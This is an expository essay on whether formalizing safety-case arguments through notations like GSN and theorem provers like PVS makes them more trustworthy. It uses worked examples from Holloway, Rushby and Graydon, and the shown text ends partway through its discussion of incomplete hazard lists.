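# Whether Formalizing Assurance Arguments Makes Them More Trustworthy

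## What an assurance argument is and what "formal" means

An assurance case is a body of evidence about a system together with an argument that the evidence supports some claim about that system. The assurance argument links the evidence to this top claim through intermediate claims. If the top claim is that the system is safe enough to use, the case is a safety case. For example, an aircraft maker may have test logs, design analyses and inspection records, and in the argument it explains why they support the claim that the aircraft is safe.

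Older methods of assurance left that explanation out. Investigators studied accidents, committees wrote down practices that would prevent a repeat, and developers documented that they had followed them. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. They set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough. The guidelines have a good record according to Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, who reports that nobody has traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. He worries that success with past systems is little evidence of how well the guidelines will work for new kinds of system or new methods of checking them. An assurance case states the rationale in writing, so people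 can examine whether it holds for a particular system.

### A small safety argument

In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway tries out different notations on an example argument. It concerns a control system whose developers had identified three hazards, labelled H1, H2 and H3. Slightly reworded, the argument runs as follows.

- Claim 1: The control system is acceptably safe, on a stated definition of "acceptably safe".
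  - Claim 1.1: The developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards.
    - Claim 1.1.1: H1 cannot occur. Evidence: formal verification.
    - Claim 1.1.2: H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, the limit for a catastrophic hazard. Evidence: fault tree analysis.
    - Claim 1.1.3: H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year, the limit for a major hazard. Evidence: fault tree analysis.
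  - Claim 1.2: The developers built the software to the integrity level appropriate to the hazards.
    - Claim 1.2.1: The primary protection system meets level 4. Evidence: records of the development process.
    - Claim 1.2.2: The secondary protection system meets level 2. Evidence: records of the development process.

Formal verification here means a mathematical proof about a model of the system. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, so that engineers can estimate how likely the event is. An integrity level is a grade for how demanding the development process was.

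The conclusion comes first and the evidence last, the reverse of the order in most prose arguments. Some statements are premises, with nothing beneath them to support them. These include the two probability limits and the assumption that levels 4 and 2 are the right levels for these hazards. The word "identified" in Claim 1.1 limits the argument to the three hazards found in somebody's analysis. That analysis is also the argument's only support for hazard completeness, the claim that there is no fourth hazard.

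Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, or Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram describes the reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims (a "strategy"), and a circle refers to an item of evidence (a "solution"). CAE is much the same but uses different shapes and reverses the arrows. According to Rushby, the bigger difference is that CAE users tend to explain at length why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram's structure to convey the argument. Neither notation is compulsory. Holloway finds diagrams harder to follow than words, and points out that lawyers and philosophers write nearly all their arguments in prose.

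The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines GSN, describes the notation as a way to document an argument that somebody asserts, and adds that using it does not establish that the argument is true. The notation does make the argument easier to challenge. The standard's introductory example assigns integrity level 4 to a primary protection system and level 2 to a secondary one, and the standard notes that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown those levels to be appropriate. The person making the argument might then have to add a justification that the first draft lacked.

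### Who reads the argument, and for what

The obvious readers of an assurance argument are the certifiers and safety assessors who decide whether the system may go into service. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), adds the engineers who refine the initial design, operators who want to change a procedure, safety engineers who monitor the system in the field and developers who modify it later. He notes that the UK Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to maintain and refine the safety case for the life of the contract, and to record the safety committee's key decisions in it.

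These people need more from the argument than a verdict. Graydon says they need to know which definition of "adequately safe" the developers adopted, how the system manages risk, how its designers assumed people would use it, which claims each piece of evidence is meant to support, and which considerations the developers thought most important. Suppose the operators of Holloway's control system want to inspect a valve once a year instead of once a month. The fault tree for H2 may be based on monthly inspection. Unless the operators can easily find that assumption in the argument, they may make the change without seeing that it threatens Claim 1.1.2, and leave everyone relying on a probability that no longer holds.

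Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes two purposes of a safety case, communication and reasoning. Communication means helping people grasp the essence of the case, explore its details and challenge it. Reasoning means making sure that the conclusion follows and that nothing is missing. The security company NCC Group (2024) makes the same distinction in a set of slides and treats both roles as necessary for systems that are "trusted and trustworthy". A change of notation can easily help one purpose and harm the other, and much of the disagreement over formalization comes from how much weight people give each.

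### Three senses of "formal"

People who disagree about formalizing an argument do not always mean the same thing by it. Graydon distinguishes three meanings.

In one sense, an argument is formal if it obeys a specified syntax, a set of rules about which elements may connect to which. In GSN, for example, a goal may rest on a solution, but not the reverse. SCSC also rules out loops, so that no goal can end up supporting itself. An argument that follows such rules is well-formed, but this is a weak property because the rules hardly constrain the content of the elements. A diagram can be well-formed even if the solution it gives for "the brakes will stop the train" is evidence that has nothing to do with the brakes.

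"Formal" can also mean written in symbols instead of natural language. Graydon's example is the claim that an aircraft's thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground, which becomes ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en ("if not on the ground, then thrust reversers not enabled"). Someone still has to define on_grnd and threv_en in natural language.

The last sense, deduction in place of induction, concerns how strongly the premises support the conclusion. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. In an inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence can still overturn it. Rushby borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.

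Most safety arguments have an inductive step at their center. Graydon states it this way: the developers did an adequate job of identifying hazards, and they have acceptably managed every hazard they identified, therefore they have acceptably managed all hazards. An accident involving a hazard nobody thought of would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise. Changing "did an adequate job of identifying hazards" to "identified all hazards" is enough to make the argument deductive, so that the conclusion follows with certainty. But the only ground for believing the new premise is that the developers did an adequate job of looking, so the inductive step has only moved into the support for that premise.

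Each sense can occur without the others.

| Argument | Specified syntax | Symbols for words | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control-system argument as a GSN diagram | Yes | No | No; the author asserts each step |
| The Socrates argument in English | No | No | Yes |
| The control-system argument in nested brackets with short names | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows an experiment in which Holloway rewrote the control-system argument in the style of the programming language LISP. This reduces Claim 1.1.2 and its support to names such as H2OK, CatHaz and FTA inside nested brackets. The result is machine-readable, meaning that software could parse its elements and links, but it has no rules a computer could use to work out whether the top claim follows. In another experiment, Holloway set out the same argument in the two columns of a school geometry proof, with statements on the left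 and reasons on the right. This layout makes the argument look like a proof but leaves it exactly as strong as it was in prose. He changed the heading "prove" to "establish" because safety arguments are rarely, if ever, deductive.

Formalizing an argument can mean giving it a defined syntax, symbolic content, deductive rules of inference, or any combination of these, so evidence that one of them helps is not evidence that the others do.

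### Validity, soundness and fallacies

An argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. To test for form, swap the meaningful words for arbitrary letters. "Every p is a q, and a is a p, therefore a is a q" holds whatever the letters stand for, so the Socrates argument is valid. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Rushby has some small specimens that show the difference:

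- All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is dead. This is invalid, since "dead" is a new term that the premises do not mention. That Socrates is in fact dead does not rescue it.
- All men are blue-eyed, and Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is blue-eyed. This is valid but unsound, because the general rule is false.
- All men are mortal, and Spiderman is a man, therefore Spiderman is mortal. This too is valid but unsound, and here the fault lies in the particular fact.

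A safety argument can contain both kinds of bad premise. "If the developers have handled every hazard, the system is safe" is a general rule, which people judge by thinking and arguing about it. "H2 has a probability below one in a million per year" is a particular claim, which people judge by looking at the evidence. In logic, both are just premises, and if either is false, the conclusion loses its support.

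The literature does not use "valid" and "sound" consistently. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, quoted by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", where "valid" seems to have its everyday meaning of well-founded. In earlier work, Rushby describes software as checking the "logical soundness" of a case, but the property software can check is validity in the strict sense above.

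A formal fallacy is an error you can still see after replacing the words with meaningless symbols. "If A then B; B; therefore A" is wrong whatever A and B mean. The textbook that Graydon follows lists eight formal fallacies, including begging the question (the conclusion is also one of the premises) and incompatible premises. Those two are slightly odd because an argument that commits either can still be valid in the strict sense. A statement follows from itself, and anything follows from contradictory premises. Catching these two fallacies therefore takes checks on the form beyond a test for validity.

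An informal fallacy is an error that only someone who knows what the words refer to can see. Arguing from ignorance, for example, means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Graydon imagines a householder who opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. Her conclusion is reasonable. An engineer who looks through a design, sees no further hazards and concludes that there are none is making an argument of the same form, but a hazard in a design is easier to overlook than a car in a garage. How much confidence either conclusion deserves depends on how good the search was, and the argument's symbolic form contains no information about that.

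### What would make an argument trustworthy

An assurance argument is trustworthy to the extent that its readers' confidence in the top claim depends on whether that claim is true. Reading the argument should make a competent assessor more confident if the system is safe and doubtful if it isn't, ideally able to identify the weak step. Holloway asks whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one, and leaves the question open. In a safety setting the consequences are at least different in kind, since the first mistake keeps a useful system out of service and the second puts a dangerous one into service.

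This is different from looking rigorous. An assessor who reads Holloway's argument in prose and then laid out as a geometry proof may feel surer the second time, although nothing about the control system has changed. It is also different from validity, and even from soundness. If operators cannot read a sound argument, they cannot use it to notice when a change in procedure makes one of its premises false.

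### The dispute

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, proposed translating the suitable parts of a safety argument into logic, so that a theorem prover could check them and human experts could spend their time on the parts that need judgment, such as identifying hazards. He used Holloway's control system as his worked example, and he meant the translation to supplement GSN and similar notations, not replace them. He said its value depended on whether faulty logic is a significant hazard in real safety cases, which he did not know, and he called for experiments to find out. Five years later, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formalization and reported that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formalization could solve. Formalization also has drawbacks, since translation takes labor and the result loses readers such as managers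 and mechanical engineers, who may never have studied symbolic logic. Rushby and Graydon both treat whether the benefits exceed the drawbacks as an empirical question. Graydon points out that formalization could make systems less safe if readers who struggle with the notation make more safety-related errors than the checker finds.

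## What a proof checker can establish about a safety argument

A tool that reports no errors in a safety argument may have confirmed only that the diagram follows the drawing rules of its notation, or it may have proved that the top claim follows from the premises. Between these two, a tool can check the values that engineers fill into argument templates.

### Three kinds of check

A program needs a record of a diagram's elements, their types, and how the arrows connect them to check that the diagram is well-formed. Graydon describes a proposal by Denney, Pai and Whiteside that represents a GSN argument as a set of nodes, each with a type and some text, plus a relation for the arrows. One of their syntax rules forbids a goal from connecting to another goal, which GSN allows, so a tool that enforced it would reject correct diagrams. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification*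 (2021) sets out element types and constraints in a form suited to software. It allows a context element to be either a claim or a reference to a document, depending on what its text means, so somebody has to read the text and label the element before a program can apply the rules.

The second check is whether the blanks in an argument pattern, a reusable template, have been filled with the right kind of entry. A pattern might begin with the claim "System X is acceptably safe", where the engineer replaces "System X" with the name of a real system. Graydon quotes an example from Matsuno's *A Design and Implementation of an Assurance Case Language* (2014) in which a user fills such a blank with "Railway hazards", which makes the argument nonsense. The tool can reject this entry if the pattern's author has declared that the blank takes a system and the tool has "Railway hazards" on record as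 a set of hazards. The declared type can also be a range of numbers, such as 0 to 100 percent for processor load.

Type checking can catch a number entered where a name should be, as it does in many programming languages. In *Design and Implementation of GSN Patterns*, Matsuno (2014) based his formal definition of GSN on functional programming languages. JST's *D-Case Editor*, an open-source tool from Japan, combines a library of GSN patterns with a prototype type checker. A false entry passes if it has the right type, for example a processor load of 40 percent when the actual load is 90 percent. Graydon adds that Matsuno's papers contain no evidence that people often misuse patterns in ways the check would catch.

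A proof needs much more preparation, because someone has to write the premises, the rules of inference and the conclusion in a formal logic. A theorem prover then looks for a derivation of the conclusion, and a proof checker checks that each step of a derivation follows the rules, though many systems do both.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | Elements, their kinds, and links | Whether the diagram obeys the notation's rules | A goal that supports itself through a loop |
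| Type check | A pattern, declared types for its blanks, and the values filled in | Whether each value is of the declared type | "Railway hazards" in place of a system |
| Proof | Premises, rules and conclusion in a logic | A derivation, or a failure to find one | A conclusion that needs a premise nobody supplied |

Only a proof establishes that an argument is valid, so the advocates' strongest claims concern proof.

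### Holloway's argument in logic

Rushby showed in 2010 what the translation involves, using the control system with three hazards from Holloway's paper. He first restructured the top of the argument so that the system is safe if the safety claim is appropriate for the system and its context, a set of hazards contains all the relevant ones, and the system handles every hazard in that set. Holloway had put the software's integrity level in a separate branch, but Rushby made it part of the treatment of each hazard.

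He then introduced symbols such as `appropriate`, `allhazards`, `handles` and `safe`. These are uninterpreted, which means that only the axioms (the statements the prover takes as given) constrain their meaning. Writing `p(a)` in place of `handles(H2)` throughout would make no difference to the proof. The advantage is that whatever the prover derives holds under every reading of the symbols that makes the axioms true. People have to supply the intended reading, which Rushby would attach to the symbols as documentation.

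Most of the axioms about the particular system have the form "if this document is good, then this statement is true." For example, `hazard_doc` stands for the hazard analysis report, and one axiom is that if `good_doc(hazard_doc)` holds, the hazards are H1, H2 and H3. The prover cannot judge the report, so reviewers read it and, if they find it adequate, add `good_doc(hazard_doc)` to the axioms to record their assent. Rushby concedes that the resulting deduction is trivial but thinks it is useful because it links a document, the statement it supports and somebody's judgment that the support is good enough. Variants of `good_doc` could keep the developers' judgment separate from the reviewers'.

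He made `allhazards` an uninterpreted function whose value comes from a documented human process. He could instead have defined the hazards by starting with every potential hazard and selecting the real ones, but that would have implied that engineers have a list of potential hazards to filter, and he says no such list exists.

These are his main axioms, without the arguments for the claim, system and context that he attaches to most symbols.

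| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| `appropriate` and `handles(h)` for every h in `allhazards` ⇒ `safe` | If the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard, the system is safe. |
| `mitigate(h)` ⇒ `handles(h)` | Mitigating a hazard is an acceptable way to handle it. |
| `mitigate(h)` = `fta(h)` ≤ `max_prob(severity(h))` and `integrity(h)` ≥ `sil(severity(h))` | Mitigation means that the fault tree probability is within the limit for hazards of that severity, and the software's integrity level is at least the level required. |
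| `max_prob(catastrophic)` = 1/1,000,000 | The limit for a catastrophic hazard is one in a million per year. |
| `sil(catastrophic)` = 5 | A catastrophic hazard requires software of level 5. |
| `good_doc(approp_claim_doc)` ⇒ `appropriate` | If its justification is good, the claim is appropriate. |
| `good_doc(hazard_doc)` ⇒ `allhazards` = {H1, H2, H3} | If the hazard analysis is good, these are all the hazards. |
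| `good_doc(hazard_doc)` ⇒ `severity(H2)` = `catastrophic` | If the hazard analysis is good, H2 is catastrophic. |
| `good_doc(H2_fta_doc)` ⇒ `fta(H2)` ≤ 1/1,000,000 | If the fault tree analysis is good, H2 is within the limit. |
| `good_doc(H2_integrity_doc)` ⇒ `integrity(H2)` = 5 | If the integrity records are good, the software meets level 5. |

Suppose the reviewers have accepted every document. The derivation then goes as follows.

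1. H2 is catastrophic, because the reviewers accepted the hazard analysis.
2. The probability limit for H2 is therefore one in a million per year, and the required integrity level is 5.
3. The probability of H2 is at most one in a million, because the reviewers accepted the fault tree analysis.
4. The software's integrity level with respect to H2 is 5, because they accepted the integrity records.
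5. H2 meets both conditions for mitigation, so `mitigate(H2)` holds.
6. Mitigation is a way of handling a hazard, so `handles(H2)` holds.
7. `handles(H3)` follows in the same way from the limits for a major hazard, and `handles(H1)` follows from the formal verification that eliminated H1.
8. H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards, because the reviewers accepted the hazard analysis.
9. The system therefore handles every hazard.
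10. The claim is appropriate, because the reviewers accepted its justification.
11. The system is safe, by the first axiom in the table.

Holloway's text gives the primary protection system level 4, while Rushby's axioms use level 5 "in some scale". The proof works with either number, as long as the required and achieved levels match.

Rushby typed his formalization into PVS, a verification system developed at SRI, almost exactly as he had printed it, and PVS checked it in seconds. He sees little value in formalizing safety cases without such pushbutton automation. His example uses first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". No program can settle every question in this logic, but safety arguments use it in simple ways. PVS can pass much of the work to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints on symbols and numbers can all be true at once. Rushby reports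 that by 2010 such solvers could often handle hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in seconds.

### Deleting a premise

The last stage of this proof has `handles(H1)`, `handles(H2)` and `handles(H3)` as premises. Without `handles(H2)`, the prover cannot derive `safe`, because it must show that the system handles every member of {H1, H2, H3} and cannot show this for H2.

A cleverer derivation would not help either. Suppose a system handles H1 and H3 but not H2, and is unsafe. Every remaining premise is true of it, since the claim is appropriate, there are three hazards, and the system handles two of them. The top-level axiom is also true, because it applies only to systems that handle every hazard. But the conclusion is false, so the argument is no longer valid.

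Reviewers could get the same result by rejecting the fault tree analysis for H2. Without `good_doc(H2_fta_doc)`, the axioms allow H2 to have any probability, even one in a hundred, so the derivation stops at step 3.

The failure does not show that the system is unsafe. The system may handle H2 well, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe that it does. The proof would succeed again if someone also deleted H2 from the list of hazards.

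Anyone would notice this gap in an argument with three hazards, but Rushby is worried about real cases, which he says typically run to thousands of pages of documentation, diagrams, analyses and tests. He imagines changing a sound case slightly so that it becomes unsound, and asks how confident we can be that a human reviewer would notice. A prover should handle the length much better, since he thinks the arguments in safety cases are "large, but simple".

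### The list of axioms behind a proof

PVS can also list the axioms it used in a proof. For a fuller version of the control-system argument, the list contains general rules and `good_doc` axioms. The general rules are to enumerate the hazards and handle each one, to eliminate or mitigate a hazard, and to apply specific probability and integrity limits at specific levels of severity. Reviewers have to vouch for the `good_doc` axioms, which cover the appropriateness of the claim, the identification and severity of the hazards, the elimination of H1, the probabilities of H2 and H3, and the integrity level of the software.

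An auditor can work through this list. Somebody has to agree that each general rule is a good one, and somebody has to have read each document and judged that it supports the statement in the axiom. This proof depends on no other axioms, so the auditor can also look for what is missing from the list. If the developers supplied a test report and the proof never uses it, the report may be irrelevant, or they may have forgotten to explain why it matters. Evidence can also be missing because the case has two separate lines of support for the same claim and the prover used only one.

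The list is only as detailed as the formalization. If operators wanted to inspect a valve less often than the fault tree for H2 assumes, they would find the fault tree analysis on the list, but they would find the inspection interval only if someone had written it as a separate premise. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, recommends breaking large items of evidence into smaller ones connected by explicit reasoning. This would reveal more such assumptions but also require more translation.

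### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Rushby divides doubts about a safety case into logic doubt, which concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and epistemic doubt, which concerns whether our knowledge of the system and its surroundings is accurate and complete. He compares this to the distinction engineers make between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). He argues that mechanical checking can largely eliminate logic doubt, while epistemic doubt needs human review.

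He describes checking the logic as an essentially clerical task, and quotes Leibniz's hope that philosophers would one day settle their disputes by saying "let us calculate". His own PVS proof of the Ontological Argument, a traditional argument for the existence of God, is formally correct, and he expects most readers to respond by looking hard at its premises. Reviewers of a formalized safety case could likewise stop asking whether the conclusion follows and ask whether the hazard analysis is any good.

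Proof checking depends on the steps being deductive, although many people regard safety arguments as inductive. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) gives two reasons for insisting on deduction above the level of the evidence. The first is that nobody can take in a large case all at once, so reviewers need to assess it one step at a time. They can assess a deductive step by checking that the subclaims imply the claim and that the rest of the case uses the same words in the same sense. An inductive step leaves a gap between the subclaims and the claim. If the gap is negligible, the author might as well call the step deductive, and if something elsewhere in the case fills it, reviewers cannot judge the step by itself.

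The second reason is that nobody can tell how big the gap is. Adding some premise would make an almost deductive step deductive, but nobody can say how doubtful that premise is without knowing what it is.

The argument about step-by-step review is the stronger of the two, because making a step deductive does not show how large the doubt is either. In the control-system proof, the doubt about missing hazards lies in the reviewers' acceptance of `hazard_doc`, so it is at least in a known place, where a particular person has to sign for it.

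### What translation brings to light

Writing an argument in logic can expose problems before any prover runs. When Rushby formalized Holloway's example again in 2013, he immediately noticed that the branch on integrity levels was not properly connected to the rest of the argument. The text does not explain how the levels of the two protection systems relate to H2 or H3. Rushby guessed that the fault tree for H2 assumes the primary system's software rarely fails, and that development to level 4 is supposed to ensure this.

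He repaired the argument with a rule that the system handles a catastrophic hazard if the software meets level 4, and a major hazard if it meets level 2. The printed rule does not mention the fault tree probabilities, which his 2010 version required as a separate condition. He therefore formalized the same few paragraphs twice, with different premises, and both versions passed the prover. Formalizing the argument did expose a real gap in a published example, which supports the advocates. But a person noticed the gap while translating, and filling it took knowledge of protection systems. An editor who asked how each paragraph supports the top claim might have found it too.

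Rushby's more practical example is fault-tolerant systems, which are meant to keep working when some of their components fail. He says many of these systems fail because components break in ways the designers did not assume. An informal argument can leave those assumptions vague. To prove that the mechanism works, engineers have to specify how many components may fail and in what ways. They can then separately estimate how likely actual failures are to stay within those limits.

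Rushby also complains that the graphical notations leave too much undefined. In a large case, one team may rely on a subclaim that another team wrote, and both need to understand it in the same way and under the same assumptions. He finds that GSN has no precise rules to ensure this and that its tools do not check it.

### "What if" tests

A reviewer of a formalized case can remove a premise and rerun the proof to see whether it still succeeds. Rushby thinks this is a better way to explore an argument than reading it. Toulmin, whose work influenced early safety cases, wanted arguments to include replies to likely objections. Rushby points out that Toulmin was writing in the 1950s for the printed page, where an author has to guess the objections in advance. Readers with a prover can try their own objections.

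To make this easy, he gives premises a switch, which he calls a defeater. The premise "birds can fly" becomes "unless there is a defeater about flying, birds can fly". At first all the defeaters are off and the argument works as before. A reviewer who knows that penguins can't fly can turn the defeater on, and the prover can then no longer conclude that Tweety the bird can fly.

In the control-system example, he imagines reviewers who worry that H2 and H3 might occur together. The exchange then goes through several rounds.

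- The developers add a joint hazard, H23, and a premise that a system which handles H2 and H3 separately also handles H23. The proof succeeds.
- The reviewers doubt this premise, since both protection systems might fail on the same occasion. They turn on its defeater, and the proof fails.
- The developers add evidence that the combined system has worked in a similar setting. The proof succeeds again.
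- The reviewers doubt that the setting was similar enough and turn on the defeater for that premise too. The proof fails.
- The developers reply that the two lines of support are independent, and that together they are enough. The reviewers accept this and replace their two objections with a premise that at most one of them is correct. The proof succeeds.

The last proof works because each line of support is sufficient on its own, so the system handles H23 if at least one of them holds. That is a strong premise, because two fairly convincing arguments can both be wrong, and independence only makes this less likely. The prover shows that safety now depends on this premise, but the reviewers still have to decide whether to believe it. They also had to think of the joint hazard themselves, because the prover had accepted the original proof, with three hazards, without it.

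Switching premises on and off can leave a set that contradicts itself, and the prover can then derive that even an unsafe system is safe. Rushby could rule this out by inspection in such a small example, but he says larger ones need an automatic check.

He connects these tests to Steele and Knight's idea that engineers design the safety case itself and can get it wrong. A flaw in the case can lead to a "certification accident", in which someone approves an unsafe system. On this view, reviewers should look for flaws in the case as systematically as safety engineers look for hazards in the system.

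### What the proposal depends on

Rushby's suspicion that faulty logic matters came mainly from his formal verification work, where the theorem prover had repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had thought were obvious or "cast iron". He also cited Greenwell and colleagues, who had found flawed reasoning in several safety cases. But proofs about software are more intricate than most safety arguments, and Rushby himself described safety arguments as simple, which makes it less clear that people often get their logic wrong. In 2010, he made the value of checking conditional on such errors being common, and he ranked experiments as the most important future task.

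By 2013 Rushby was bolder, writing that evaluating a safety argument "can—and should—largely be reduced to calculation" and that large cases require automated help. In the same paper he called his proposals deliberately speculative and advised researchers to "try this out and see if it works". Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey who openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis to be tested. Rushby has kept working on the approach. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make logical soundness one of four perspectives on how much confidence a case deserves.

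His 2010 thought experiment could serve as one of the tests he asked for. Researchers could remove a necessary premise from a realistic safety case, give the case to experienced reviewers, and count how many notice the gap. If nearly all do, a proof checker would add little protection against that kind of error. If many miss it, the advocates would have evidence of a problem that formal checking can solve, but they would still need to show that such errors occur in real safety cases.

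## What checking the form leaves unproved

A proof checker can confirm that a safety claim follows from its premises, but the premises may still be false, or true only when read in incompatible senses. Graydon illustrates the second problem with a three-line program in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives their consequences.

### The Desert Bank

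| Line of the program | In words |
|---|---|
| `is_a(desert_bank, bank)` | The Desert Bank is a bank. |
| `adjacent(bank, river)` | Banks are adjacent to rivers. |
| `adjacent(X, Y) :- is_a(X, Z), adjacent(Z, Y)` | If X is a Z, and Zs are adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y. |

Prolog sets X to the Desert Bank, Z to bank and Y to river, and derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. But the Desert Bank is a financial institution, and "bank" in the second line means the edge of a river. This is equivocation, the use of one word for two things, which Aristotle identified in 350 BCE.

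No check of form can find the error, because a sound argument can have the same form: North Quay is a quay, quays are adjacent to water, so North Quay is adjacent to water. Replacing the words in both arguments with arbitrary letters makes the arguments identical. A checker that works only from the form therefore has to accept both or reject both, even if it uses a more powerful prover.

Rushby calls the separation of reasoning from subject matter the hallmark of logic. This separation makes automatic checking possible, but it also means that a checker can accept the faulty Desert Bank argument.

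Strictly speaking, the Desert Bank argument is valid. If "bank" means a financial institution throughout, the second line is false, and if it means the edge of a river, the first line is false. But a reader who takes each line by itself will naturally choose the meaning that makes it true, and so accept both. Using two symbols, `financial_bank` and `river_bank`, would make the proof fail. Writing a definition for every symbol might well prompt someone to do this, but a person still has to notice that there are two meanings.

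In a real safety case, the two meanings would probably be more alike. Suppose one team uses "response time" for the time a processor takes to compute a braking command, and another uses it for the time between the driver pressing the pedal and the brakes gripping. If both teams write `response_time`, the prover will combine their premises as if they described the same quantity.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. They recommend building each deductive step from two elementary rules: combine several claims into one, and infer B from A and "if A then B". They warn that even with such simple logic, equivocation can still occur, and so can circular reasoning, in which a premise assumes the conclusion. A tool can detect the circularity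 if the premise and conclusion use the same symbol, but not if the author has worded them differently.

### False rules

Some premises are general rules, and a prover applies them whether or not they are true. Graydon gives the example `code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed ⇒ meets_deadlines`, meaning that software meets its deadlines if its code has been reviewed and has passed its unit tests. Deadlines matter in control software because a correct braking command is useless if it arrives too late. But unit tests run small pieces of a program separately, so the code can pass both review and testing and still miss its deadlines because the processor has too much other work.

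If an engineer enters this rule as an axiom and both conditions hold, the prover derives `meets_deadlines` in one step. The derivation is valid because the conclusion follows from what the engineer asserted.

The same trick works on any argument. Adding the axiom "if all the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes the argument valid, however weak the premises are, without showing anything new about the system. Developers under pressure to produce a proof can always do this, so reviewers learn little from a successful proof until they have examined its axioms.

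Some added premises are more useful than the deadline rule, which only restates the unproved inference from tests to timing. One of Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical claims is that it would take at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims support it, about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency protocol. These aren't enough, because days might pass between one activity and the next. The argument therefore includes another premise, that the activities follow one another without delay. Requiring a deductive step helped here because it gave reviewers a specific doubt to investigate, for example by asking who has to approve the shutdown and whether that person is available at weekends.

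A tool's defaults also affect how much of this it catches. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Clarissa/ASCE, a tool for building safety cases by their method. To establish validity, it checks the structure of the diagram, mainly that everything is connected, there is a single top claim, and every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. It doesn't interpret the claims. It treats every reasoning step as sound unless a user attaches a defeater to it, so the deadline rule, drawn as a step in the diagram, would pass until somebody objected. Bloomfield and Rushby do require a written justification for each step, but they leave people to judge its quality.

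Rushby's best reply is that PVS lists the rules a proof has used, so an auditor would see the deadline rule. This is an advantage over a long report, where the rule would be easy to miss, but the auditor still needs to know something about timing to see what is wrong with the rule.

### Evidence that doesn't support its claim

Other premises are particular facts, and the evidence for them may be unsuitable. Graydon imagines an engineer who asserts `wcet(task_1, 250)` because of "unit test results". WCET stands for worst-case execution time, the longest a task could take. Unit tests measure how long the task took on the inputs somebody tried, and it might take longer on a different input.

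In Rushby's style of formalization, the axiom would be that if the test report is good, the worst case is 250. A reviewer might read the report, find that the engineers ran the tests carefully and recorded them accurately, and approve it. The report would be good in every respect except that it doesn't establish a worst case. The prover can't detect this problem because it receives only the reviewer's approval.

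Bloomfield and Rushby try to expose such mismatches by splitting the use of evidence into two steps, from the evidence to a claim about "something measured" and from that claim to one about "something useful". For `task_1`, the measured claim is that no test took longer than 250, and the useful claim is that no run ever will. Someone then has to justify inferring the second claim from the first.

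They illustrate the danger with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favor armoring the fuselage. But these planes had all survived, so the figures showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. Planes with badly damaged engines had mostly not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armoring the engines instead. Even with accurate counts and a valid proof based on them, the advice to armor the fuselage would have been wrong.

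How good evidence needs to be also depends on what could happen if it is misleading. DO-178C, as Rushby describes, sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software but only 26 for Level D, three levels down. The same test report might therefore be adequate for a cabin display but not for flight controls. In a formalization, the premise `good_doc(test_report)` looks the same in both cases unless the formalization also states the standard the report had to meet.

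None of this refutes Rushby, who never claimed that a prover could judge evidence. In his 2013 paper he proposed a proof rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, on the same limit. Jones says that we can prove at most that a program satisfies its formal specification, and that whether the specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

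### A hazard missing from the list

Hazard completeness is the most serious of these gaps, because here the false premise is about something nobody has thought of. In Rushby's formalization of Holloway's control system, the prover derives `safe` by showing that the system handles every hazard in the set {H1, H2, H3}. Suppose the hazard analysis had missed H2, which is a real and catastrophic hazard. The axiom about hazards would then be:

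`good_doc(hazard_doc)` ⇒ `allhazards` = {H1, H3}

The reviewers read the hazard report, find it thorough and accept it. The prover needs only `handles(H1)` and `handles(H3)`, and again derives `safe`.

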